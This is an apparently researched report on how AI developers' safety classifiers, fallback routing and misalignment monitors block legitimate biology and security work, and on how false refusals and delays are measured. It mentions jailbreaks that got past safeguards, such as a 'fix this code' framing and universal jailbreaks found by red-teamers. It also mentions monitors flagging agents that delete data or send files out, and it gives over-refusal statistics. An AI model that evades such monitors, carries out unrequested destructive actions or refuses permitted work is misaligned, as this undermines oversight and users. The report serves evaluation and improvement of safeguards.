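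In its account of its biology safeguards, Anthropic accepts that legitimate users will sometimes get the weaker model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Fallback disrupts their work less than a refusal would. If the engineer's bug is simple, Opus 4.8 may write a good trigger program. If she chose Fable because the bug is hard, she may get a plausible program that doesn't work. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block her again.

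After a flagged request switches the conversation to Opus, Anthropic's apps stay on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, which they can do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

Fallback is off by default in the API. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer who hasn't set it up receives a response marked as a refusal, either before any text arrives or partway through. The model's own refusals carry the same mark as classifier blocks, but a category field identifies the classifier responsible for a block. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity isn't one of those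 categories, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

In the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI let users decide whether to switch models. While a check was running, Codex could offer to retry the request on Luna, and OpenAI promised that this control would never switch models silently. OpenAI had been less open when it sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2 earlier, since at first only an alpha version of the Codex command-line tool showed users a notice of the switch.

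The retry option lets the engineer choose between waiting for Sol and getting a faster answer from Luna, a weaker model. This is better than automatic fallback if she knows how hard her problem is. But someone has to be there to choose, and the offer appears before she knows whether the safety reasoner will release Sol's answer. Luna may also refuse her request, because its other safeguards still apply.

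### Asking the user: Astra's misalignment monitor

OpenAI added a misalignment monitor to Astra, alongside the safeguard system it had built for GPT-5.6. The monitor looks for signs that an agent is doing something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data or sending sensitive files elsewhere. It reads the conversation and the agent's written reasoning and actions while the agent works, instead of approving each step in advance.

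Suppose the engineer tells Astra to clear out an old test environment before running her patch. The agent deletes hundreds of files, as she wanted, but the monitor flags the deletion as possibly unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the task may pause, and she can open an explanation called "Review findings". If the deletions match what she intended and the product offers the option, she can let the task continue. The monitor stays on and may pause the task again.

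When a safeguard stops an agent because its action may not be what the user intended, the user can settle the matter because she knows what she meant. A developer can therefore turn some mistaken stops of this kind into short reviews. This wouldn't work when the user is suspected of misuse, since an attacker would also approve the action, so the developer needs other evidence in those cases.

Even in OpenAI's own apps, a review isn't always possible. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system may end a chat permanently, without a detailed explanation, on mobile or when the customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain its data. The user can then only check the work the agent has already done.

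The API is less forgiving. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the system can return an error and stop a conversation, with no general way to resume it. What happens also depends on how the developer connects to the model:

- In the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for agents, the monitor can stop a conversation if the developer uses one of three features that let the system follow it from one request to the next.
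- Without any of those features, the monitor still checks each request and can send alerts, but it can't stop the conversation automatically.
- The monitor doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

OpenAI says a flag doesn't establish that the user or the agent did anything wrong, but a company running Astra over the API still has to treat each stop as an incident. OpenAI tells developers to halt further actions, keep the records, and have the person responsible compare what the agent did with the intended work. It also advises against automatically retrying the blocked workflow.

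### Why long agent tasks suffer more than chats

An agent working for hours goes through many more checks than a single question does, so even a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up. The agent also reads a lot of material that the user never typed. Anthropic's classifiers check files, web search results and content from connected services, and any of these can trigger a block. For example, an agent asked to fix an upload bug might open an old bug report containing attack code and be blocked because of that code.

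Long tasks also look more like the misuse that OpenAI most wants to prevent. OpenAI argues that a model gives an attacker serious help with hacking only over dozens to hundreds of steps, so its GPT-5.6 policy is more lenient with a person looking for flaws than with an agent doing so over a long period. The engineer is clearly leading the work if she asks about one function at a time. If she tells an agent to go through the whole codebase overnight and confirm every flaw it finds, her purpose is the same but the activity is much closer to what the policy restricts. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it warned that they might wrongly flag long-running agents, even on work that didn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

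An interruption also does more harm in the middle of a task. Someone chatting with a model notices a pause within seconds and can rephrase the question or choose another model, but an agent working overnight may sit idle until morning. Automatic fallback avoids that delay, but the weaker model then has to continue a plan it didn't make. When Anthropic's API switches models partway through a streamed answer, it passes on only the text written so far, without other material such as the first model's tool calls. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One false alarm early in a task can therefore lower the quality of much of the later work.

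Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Because Astra's misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. If the agent was moving customer records from one database to another, a mistaken stop could leave some records in each, and before restarting the job, someone would have to work out which ones had moved.

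## Measuring false refusals and delays

To measure how often its safeguards stop legitimate work, a developer has to count the wrong blocks and choose a total to compare them with. In the first worked example below, 4,995 wrong blocks make up 0.5% of all legitimate requests and 86% of all blocks. Both figures are correct, but publishing only one can make the safeguards seem much more or less accurate than publishing only the other.

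| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | legitimate requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked |
| Recall | prohibited requests blocked ÷ all prohibited requests |
| Task completion rate | legitimate tasks finished ÷ legitimate tasks started |
| Added waiting time | time with safeguards − time without them, at the median and the 99th percentile |

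Half of all requests wait no longer than the median, and 99 in 100 wait no longer than the 99th percentile. A developer can also calculate the first three measures for flags that only trigger a review, but should report those results separately from those for blocks.

### What each measure hides

A false-positive rate is an average over all legitimate requests, most of which have nothing to do with security or biology. If everyone sends the same number of requests, a rate of 0.5% could mean that every user loses one request in 200, or that 1% of users lose half of theirs and nobody else loses any.

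A small, unsigned outside test of Claude Fable 5 found similarly uneven errors. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable and, as a control, Claude Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus answered all of them. Fable's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

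The 36% applies only to that mix of subjects, and a test with more mathematics would have given a lower figure for the same classifier. The result is still believable, because Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

The share of blocked requests that were legitimate depends heavily on how common misuse is, so it can change even when the safeguard hasn't. It also leaves out the legitimate requests that got through.

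Recall measures only the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks, so a safeguard that also blocks every legitimate request can have perfect recall. OpenAI acknowledges a mild case of this problem in GPT-6 Luna, a small model it released after Astra. It says some of Luna's higher scores for resisting jailbreaks may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

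Task completion is closer to what users care about, but it doesn't show how much effort a task took or which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models, and still set a record score. Across several tests, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, but it dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. Anyone measuring completion therefore has to decide whether to count answers from the weaker model.

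A task can also fail because the model isn't good enough. Running the same tasks with looser safeguards helps to separate these failures from those caused by the safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards, and 92% with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, meaning authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Astra can do most of these tasks, so the safeguards account for most of the gap. However, OpenAI may intend to block some of the tasks for ordinary users, so the gap isn't a count of false refusals.

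### Why most blocks can hit legitimate work

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are prohibited. The safeguard has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a recall of 80.6%, which is OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity checks on a deliberately hard test set. The other numbers are invented.

The safeguard blocks 806 of the 1,000 prohibited requests. It also blocks 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or 0.5%. Legitimate requests therefore account for 86% of the 5,801 blocked requests.

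Better recall would barely reduce the share of blocks that are wrong. If the safeguard caught all 1,000 prohibited requests, that share would still be 83%. With recall unchanged, it would fall to 38% if prohibited requests were ten times as common. With misuse at 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the blocks to be correct.

Whether 86% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. The safeguard in the example lets 99.5% of legitimate requests through, so many users would never notice it. But if the developer also counts each block against the user's account as evidence of possible misuse, most of that evidence is about people who did nothing wrong.

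A developer can estimate both error figures by having people review a random sample of blocks. If reviewers read 200 of the 5,801 and judge 172 legitimate, the share of wrong blocks is 86%. That implies about 4,990 wrong blocks, and dividing by a million requests gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The developer can divide by all requests, rather than only legitimate ones, because nearly all of them were legitimate.

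Recall is much harder to estimate from real use. The 194 prohibited requests that the safeguard missed are among the 994,199 it let through, so a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about two of them. Developers therefore measure recall on test sets of examples they already believe the safeguard should catch.

### How errors add up over a long task

In another invented example, an agent's task goes through 200 checks, each with a 0.05% chance of wrongly stopping it. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so they wrongly interrupt about 9.5% of tasks. With 1,000 checks per task, they interrupt about 39%.

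Real checks are unlikely to be independent. If an agent opens a file about malware, the text stays in the conversation and can trigger repeated false alarms. If the total number of false alarms stays the same, at about one per ten tasks, but they all fall on 1% of the tasks, each of those tasks gets about ten alarms and the rest get none. A developer therefore can't calculate the share of interrupted tasks from the error rate of a single check and has to count the tasks directly.

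According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the fallback to Opus triggered in under 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that this figure suits chats better than agents. For someone typing questions, a session is close to a single request, while an agent's session can contain hundreds of tool calls over several hours.

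The objection is good, because the average across chat and agent sessions can be low even when the rate for agents is very high. In a hypothetical case where 95% of sessions are chats with a fallback rate of 3% and the other 5% are agent runs with a rate of 40%, the overall rate would be 4.85%. Anthropic's actual rates for the two may be much closer.

Anthropic's 5% also counts every fallback, mistaken or not, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong fallback at that time. The exam test's 36% doesn't contradict it, because half of that test's questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, while most people's sessions are about other subjects.

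### Measuring delay

Averages are especially misleading for delays because most requests have none. If 2% of requests are delayed by 20 seconds and the rest aren't delayed, the mean delay is 0.4 seconds and the median is zero. Only the 99th percentile, 20 seconds, shows how long the affected users waited.

The 99th percentile wait can also miss delays if they are rare enough. If 0.5% of requests waited ten minutes and the rest did not wait, the 99th percentile would be zero. It is safer to report the share of requests that waited and how long they waited.

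Rare delays add up for agents. An agent that makes 200 requests, each with a 2% chance of a 20-second wait, waits four times on average, for a total of 80 seconds. About 98% of such tasks have at least one wait, even though the median request has none. The delay hardly matters for an unattended overnight job, but four unexplained pauses may be enough to make an engineer watching her screen switch to a different tool.

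A developer can measure these waits by recording when a safeguard paused the text and when the text resumed. Total response time is a poor measure because it also increases when the answer is long or the servers are busy. The developer should treat cancelled requests separately. If someone gives up after five seconds of a 20-second review, the log records a five-second wait. Including these requests makes the average wait look shorter, even though they come from the users who were most annoyed.

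### Deciding whether a block was wrong

Every measure in the table except added waiting time requires someone to separate legitimate requests from prohibited ones. Developers can do this in several ways, and each produces a different kind of error.

User reports take the least effort to collect. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, relaying The Register, counted more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about the coding tool Claude Code blocking seemingly harmless content. Users said it had refused prompts in Russian, flagged material from cybersecurity courses and, when they connected through the API, failed to recognise exemptions that Anthropic had already approved. Such reports are good for finding types of error, and Anthropic can easily check the complaint about exemptions against its own records. But evaluators can't calculate an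 error rate from these complaints without knowing how many people had the same problem and did not report it.

Appeals usually include more evidence, because customers have to explain their work to regain access. The appeal route OpenAI describes for cybersecurity checks in the API is for customers whose access it has limited. Someone who had a single answer blocked has little reason to contact support, and someone whose limit ends within a week may prefer to wait.

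Experts in biology or security can read blocked conversations and judge whether the policy allowed them. This is probably the best method for hard cases, but expert review is slow and expensive, so it can cover only a sample.

A model with a written policy can label thousands of conversations in the same time. It can also find refusals that a simple count of blocks would miss. BioTIER, a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses a jury of models to find "soft" refusals, in which the tested model doesn't decline outright but doesn't really answer the question. However, a grading model may resemble the safety reasoner that made the original decision. If both misread a conversation in the same way, the grader will confirm the mistake and the measured false-positive rate will be too low. Checking a sample of the grader's labels against expert judgements would reveal some of these mistakes.

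A developer can compare a request with its stated purpose. This works better in a preview than in a public release, because the developer knows which organisations are taking part and can ask them. If an engineer says she was testing a patch, her employer can confirm it.

### Disagreement over dual-use work

Some blocks remain disputed even when everyone agrees on the facts. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Experts might disagree about whether helping with similar work counts as supporting drug research or helping to make a poison.

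Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, and clearly benign requests, plus a "safety margin" of very likely benign requests that it blocks as a precaution. It counts blocks in the safety margin as false positives, but counts blocks on dual-use requests, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, as correct.

Suppose Fable's safeguards block 1,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, 700 are dual-use work by professionals and 200 fall in the safety margin. By Anthropic's method, 20% of the blocks are wrong. A company doing drug research might reasonably say 90%. More careful labelling wouldn't resolve the difference, because the two sides disagree about what the policy should allow.

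A developer could also lower its false-positive rate by changing its policy. If Anthropic reclassified those 200 borderline requests as dual-use, the number of wrong blocks would fall to zero even though the model would still refuse all of them. Readers could spot such a change if the developer published the total number of blocks alongside the false-positive rate.

When reviewers disagree, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If two experts review 200 blocked requests and agree that 130 were wrongly blocked and 20 were rightly blocked, but disagree on the other 50, the share wrongly blocked is between 65% and 90%.

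### Users who rephrase or give up

Many users don't report a false refusal. They may reword the request, switch to another model, or do the work by hand. If a user succeeds on the fourth attempt, counting by request gives three blocks and one answer, while counting by task gives one finished task. A user who leaves after the first block adds only one block to the request count, although she may have lost an afternoon's work.

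A developer can search its logs for possible signs of false refusals, such as a blocked request followed by a similar one, a retry on a smaller model, or a session that ends right after a refusal. None of these proves that the block was wrong, because attackers also rephrase their requests and leave when they fail. The developer could ask the users in a sample of these sessions what they were trying to do, which is easy with a few dozen partners but impractical with millions of customers.

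Usage logs don't record tasks that users never attempt. After a few refusals, a security team may stop giving the model any work that mentions exploits. The number of blocks then falls, and the safeguard appears to have improved. Asking participants which tasks they have stopped trying is probably the only way to detect this.

Users also can't report a safeguard they don't know about. frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* relays a post in which Anthropic's developer account defended the hidden limits that Fable 5 at first placed on some AI-development work. The post said invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly because users can't probe them for weaknesses, and so could launch quickly with very few false positives. That may be true, but Anthropic gave up the main way to check it, since a user who gets a worse answer without a notice will probably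 just think the model did badly.

### Requests the developer can't read

OpenAI doesn't store the content of API requests from customers with zero data retention agreements. It applies an extra check to each of these requests, and the check may return the error code `cyber_policy`, sometimes partway through an answer.

OpenAI can presumably count these errors, but it can't read the request afterward to judge whether the error was justified. It therefore has to estimate its false-positive rate mostly from customers whose data it can review. If the customers with the strictest confidentiality rules also do the most sensitive work, the estimate will be too low.

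Forrester reports that Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days. This should make disputed blocks easier to investigate, but customers have to accept that Anthropic keeps a copy of their work during that time.

Customers could also do the labelling themselves. When it announced the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said it was working with businesses on detection methods that preserve privacy and on safety controls that customers operate. OpenAI didn't present these as ways to measure errors, but a bank that ran such a control could review the blocked requests itself and send OpenAI only the totals. OpenAI would then have to trust the bank's judgement about its own employees.

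### What developers have published

The safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 system card reports recall but no false-positive rate. In OpenAI's tests, the two-tier system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. The test set combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. Specialists in both fields checked the examples.

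OpenAI built the test set to be difficult, so recall on ordinary misuse may be higher. The set tests whether the system flags risky activity, so a high score doesn't show that the system allows legitimate work.

The card also splits the cybersecurity figure. The system caught 74.9% of examples by checking the prompt and 79.8% by checking the generated text, compared with 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that at least one check caught the example, checking prompts added only 0.8 percentage points to what checking the generated text caught. It may also have added false refusals, and without a false-positive rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the gain was worth it.

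OpenAI also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than previous models' safeguards did. If the traffic is comparable, catching more of the same kinds of activity could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught less than a tenth of it. OpenAI is therefore probably blocking a wider range of activity too. It acknowledges that this can create friction for benign users but doesn't estimate how much.

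The card does give an error rate for one layer of the biology safeguards. OpenAI tested how often the models themselves refuse benign biology requests, without the classifiers or the safety reasoner. GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of them, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% and Sol refused 1.1%. This is a large improvement, but preview users' requests to Sol also had to pass the other layers. The section has no equivalent score for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had specifically warned that defensive work can look like an attack.

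For Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 2.2% of benign biology requests on the same kind of test, twice Sol's rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both can be true because the general claim covers many subjects besides biology. A biologist who relied on the overview to predict fewer refusals might therefore get more.

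The closest thing to a published false-positive rate for a complete set of safeguards comes from SecureBio. As OpenAI reports in the Astra card, SecureBio ran BioTIER on versions of both models with their safeguards switched on:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The stronger protection OpenAI gave Astra came with more false refusals. Out of every 1,000 benign requests in such a test, Astra would refuse 47 and Sol 10, while Astra would miss about half as many harmful requests as Sol. These figures are more useful than most because they come from an outside organisation and include soft refusals. But they cover only biology, and the rates may be different for the requests people really send.

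Anthropic has published comparisons without the underlying rates. In August 2026, it said an update to Fable 5's safeguards had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how many fallbacks remain. The share of biology requests that triggered a fallback could have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

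Delays have received even less attention. OpenAI had asked whether preview users could work "efficiently" as well as reliably, but the card it published when the preview ended gives no waiting times in its section on safeguards. It doesn't report how many answers the activation classifiers paused, for how long, or how many of them turned out to be allowed.

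## How feedback changes the way safeguards read context

When it announced the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said partners' feedback would help it improve how the safeguards "interpret context". Context is everything around a request that affects whether the model should answer it, including who owns the system involved, whether the owner has agreed to a test, what the user said earlier, and what the account has done before. An engineer testing her own patch and an attacker may type the same words, so a safeguard that can't use context has to either block both or help both.

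### Two similar requests with different right answers

Two conversations might end with messages that are identical except for a server's address. Each user asks the model to write a file that triggers an overflow in some upload software, and to check that the file crashes the server at that address.

In one conversation, an engineer is debugging, which OpenAI's policy allows. She has pasted in her company's upload code and her draft patch, and the address belongs to a test machine at her company. In the other, a user preparing an attack has already asked which companies run the same software and how to keep a crash out of the logs, and the address belongs to one of those companies.

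Permission can matter even when the user doesn't own the system. If a client hires the engineer to test its live server, she is attacking someone else's system with the owner's agreement. OpenAI considers such tests on production systems highly dual-use, and says GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some of them even for approved defenders. It can therefore be right to answer a request from a vetted tester's account but refuse the same request from an ordinary one.

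Any of this context can be false. An attacker can paste in the same code, claim to own the server and ask for a patch he will never use. If the software is open source, having the code proves nothing, and a file that crashes the engineer's copy will crash everyone else's too. An internal network address is slightly better evidence, but an attacker who has broken into a company can supply one as well.

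The same problem arose with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes the jailbreak of that model as a request to "fix this code", since repairing a flaw involves much of the same work as exploiting it. He argues that if a classifier were good enough to allow the defensive request from the start, attackers would have no need to trick it, and the safeguards could concentrate on the later steps of an attack. This is a good argument for judging requests by what they lead to, but it only works if the safeguards can detect those later steps and if knowing about the flaw doesn't already give the attacker most of what they need.

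OpenAI tells users that rewording a request doesn't change whether its policy allows it. That is true of the policy, but safeguards have to assess the request as written, so an honest engineer's poorly explained task may appear more suspicious than an attacker's well-explained one.

### From a complaint to a fix

If the safeguards block the engineer's request, she can press the thumbs-down button or report the mistake in Codex with `/feedback`, which OpenAI set up for reporting wrongly rerouted requests. If this keeps happening, OpenAI asks her to contact support with the exact safety message, the model and product, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. Removing those details protects her company but may also remove whatever triggered the block.

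OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it does with a report of a mistaken block after that. For jailbreaks, it says staff reproduce each new one, assess and prioritise it, fix it, and add it to a permanent set of tests. Mistaken blocks need much the same process.

First, a tester has to reproduce the block, which can be hard because language models don't give the same answer every time. If the safeguards stop a request in 30% of runs, a single repeat has a 70% chance of going through even without a fix. Ten repeats would all go through only about 3% of the time, so ten clean runs are decent evidence that a fix worked. The tester also needs the whole conversation and an account in the same state as the engineer's, since earlier flags can affect the result.

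A reviewer compares the refused request with the written policy. If the policy forbids the request, the safeguard worked correctly and the complaint is about the policy. Otherwise, the refusal was false, and the reviewer needs to find which layer caused it. The wording of the refusal helps identify the layer, because the model writes its own refusals while the outer safeguards show a standard notice. Rerunning the request with one layer switched off at a time is more reliable.

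A safeguard may block legitimate work because the user's access is set up incorrectly, rather than because it misclassified the request. Approved defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak programme can still get unexpected safety messages, and OpenAI tells them to check first that they are using the approved organisation, the intended project and the right model name. If the project setting is wrong, relaxing the classifier would weaken the safeguard and leave the defender blocked.

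Finally, the developer picks a fix and tests it against known attacks before shipping it. OpenAI did this kind of testing with one universal jailbreak. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the jailbreak, about as many as without it. OpenAI reports that with blocking on, the attack first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks and, after further changes, on none. If a later change made to help legitimate users raised that figure above zero, OpenAI would know that the change had let the old attack work again. A test like this can't find attacks that nobody has tried yet.

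### What each fix changes and what it costs

Moving a threshold is the quickest fix. A classifier might score each message from 0 to 1 and flag anything above 0.60. If the engineer's request scores 0.64, raising the threshold to 0.70 lets it through, along with every attack that scores between 0.60 and 0.70. The safety reasoner would miss those attacks too, because it only receives flagged messages. A new threshold also doesn't change how the classifier uses context, so if the engineer and the attacker both score 0.64, no threshold can separate them.

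Rewriting the safety reasoner's policy can help it separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that a developer can change the policy without retraining the model, whereas a conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and usually has to be retrained when the policy changes. In the engineer's case, a new rule might allow a program that only crashes the software if the user supplied the code and is testing a patch, but block it if the target is someone else's live system.

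Adjusting policies in response to real use is probably the fix best suited to a short preview. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about how people use the models. But attackers can learn about an exception and write their requests to fit it. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also be more accurate on complex risks.

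A developer can also add borderline examples to the training data for a classifier or the main model. It should add both halves of a pair like the one above. If it adds only the engineer's conversation, the model may learn that crashing servers is fine, instead of learning that testing your own server is fine.

OpenAI did something like this for biology when it trained GPT-5.6, adding data around the refusal boundaries where earlier models had been weak. OpenAI reports that Sol refused fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5, but that the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3% for the most dangerous requests and from 92.6% to 91.1% for dual-use requests. The share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests therefore rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI doesn't say that the new data caused either the drop in refusals or the drop in safe answers. Retraining is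 also slow, and OpenAI may have to repeat a fix to Sol's activation classifiers for Terra's.

Sometimes the monitor needs to read more of the conversation. If it reads only the engineer's last message, a request to crash a server, it misses the code and patch in her earlier messages. Reading more text takes more computing power and slows the review, which matters most for agents with very long histories. It also lets attackers pad a conversation with innocent material. And it won't always reduce blocks, since the earlier messages are what expose the user who asked about the logs.

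OpenAI's safety reasoner already receives the flagged conversation. IT Brief UK, summarising the company's July launch announcement, reported that a reasoning monitor reviews conversations for possible harm instead of relying only on classifier flags. OpenAI's two system cards describe the same design in the same words, which suggests that it was not a change made after the preview.

Account history can help with claims that a single conversation can't settle. Someone who has spent six months fixing bugs in one company's software is more believable when she says she works there. But a new customer has no such history, and the history on a stolen account belongs to someone else. If a false alarm stays on a user's record, it also makes their next request look more suspicious, which can produce another false alarm. A developer that corrects a mistaken block therefore needs to remove the flag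 from the account too.

The last option is to leave the safeguard unchanged and move the user to trusted access, which doesn't help the next engineer with the same problem. The developer also stops getting reports of the public safeguards' mistakes from the people who do the most security work, because they no longer encounter those safeguards.

Even with trusted access, OpenAI knows who the user is but not whether they have permission to test a particular server, because that depends on an agreement OpenAI hasn't seen. OpenAI therefore tells developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before it runs. It also recommends pausing unclear cases for a person to approve, and stopping if no reviewer is available.

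### Why the fix has to match the layer

OpenAI's figures for its Daybreak programme show how serious a mistake a developer could make by fixing the wrong layer. Since 10 August 2026, the programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the cyber guardrails around general-purpose models such as Sol, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's internal measure of advanced security requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, covers exploit chains, login bypasses, and attempts to gain higher privileges on a system. The full results include the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

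| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

If a Blue customer complained about one of these refusals, relaxing OpenAI's classifiers would not help, because the refusal almost certainly came from the model.

One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Sol refused it both with the standard safeguards and through Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. The user doesn't specify whose computer it is or why they want the program, so a better reading of the conversation's context can't explain GPT-5.6-Cyber's answer. OpenAI had moved the judgement of context to its customer vetting.

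By contrast, the outer safeguards do most of the blocking on other kinds of work, such as proof-of-concept exploits, where Daybreak Blue raised Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90%. Changing a classifier or the reasoner's policy could make a big difference there. A developer therefore can't assume that all security refusals have the same source.

The completion rate can also easily be misread as a measure of false refusals or of skill. It doesn't measure false refusals because OpenAI means to refuse many of these requests from ordinary customers, and a model that helped everyone, including criminals, would score 100%. As for skill, The Next Web read the rise to 95.0% as a change in compliance rather than intelligence, and OpenAI's other results mostly support that. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at some exploit tasks, but Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, and on a harder exploit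 test under the standard limit of 300 turns.

The jump from 57.3% to 95.0% is also the clearest public case of user feedback changing how often an OpenAI model refuses. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI says the new model addresses this. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, who had early access, said fewer unnecessary refusals helped authorised researchers keep their momentum. He is a partner quoted in a product announcement, so his praise isn't independent evidence, but the change in the refusal rate is large. However, the complaints came from specialists using an earlier security model, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI learned from the GPT-5.6 preview.

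### What changed between the preview and the release

The best evidence about the preview comes from comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, with the release card, published on 9 July. Their safeguards sections are nearly identical, so the changes are fairly easy to find.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conclusion | Safeguards sufficient for the preview period | Safeguards sufficient for general availability |
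| Main points in the introduction | Five | Six; the new one covers the "ten times" figure, friction and retries |
| Biology recall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity recall, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity recall, checking prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity recall, checking generated text | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Harmless biology requests refused by Sol itself | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Outside attacks on the safeguards | Short mention | Separate accounts of work by four private groups and a UK government body |
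| Trusted access for cybersecurity | General description | Adds permitted tasks, account-security rules and limits on high-risk users and places |

The descriptions of the threats, monitoring design, automated attacks and account reviews didn't change in substance. Nor did the scores for how the models themselves handle biology requests. OpenAI may not have rerun those tests, but matching scores are what we'd expect if it had changed only the systems around the models. Thirteen days is enough time to change a threshold or a written policy, but not much time to retrain and retest a large model.

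In a point added to the introduction, OpenAI claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of older models. It describes its approach as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". The tenfold difference may not be a result of the preview, though, because it could already have existed on 26 June.

Activity that is "potentially" harmful can also be legitimate. If the older safeguards blocked 100 requests a day and 30 of them were legitimate, a tenfold increase with the same mix would mean 300 legitimate requests blocked each day. OpenAI hasn't published the real mix, which could be better or worse, or explained how it counted the activity.

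The retry option isn't clearly a result of the preview either. According to the release card, users of ChatGPT and Codex can easily retry a request on a less capable model, but Codex already offered a retry on Luna during the preview. At most, the preview led OpenAI to extend the option to ChatGPT, which wasn't part of the preview. A retry also makes a mistaken block less of a nuisance but doesn't remove it.

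### Did the preview loosen or tighten the safeguards?

From June to July, recall on the cybersecurity test set rose by 3.3 percentage points for checks on prompts, but fell by 1.2 points for checks on generated text and by 1.0 point for the whole system. If the set had 500 examples, the overall drop would be five examples. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set or say whether it stayed the same, so such a small drop doesn't show that the safeguards got looser. Even a large drop in recall wouldn't prove that fewer legitimate users were being blocked.

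The red-team attacks provide better evidence for tightening. Four private red-teaming organisations began testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month. Unlike real attackers, they could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI says it used their findings to strengthen its policies and systems, and that it dealt with every finding before launch.

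The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access but was less satisfied. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

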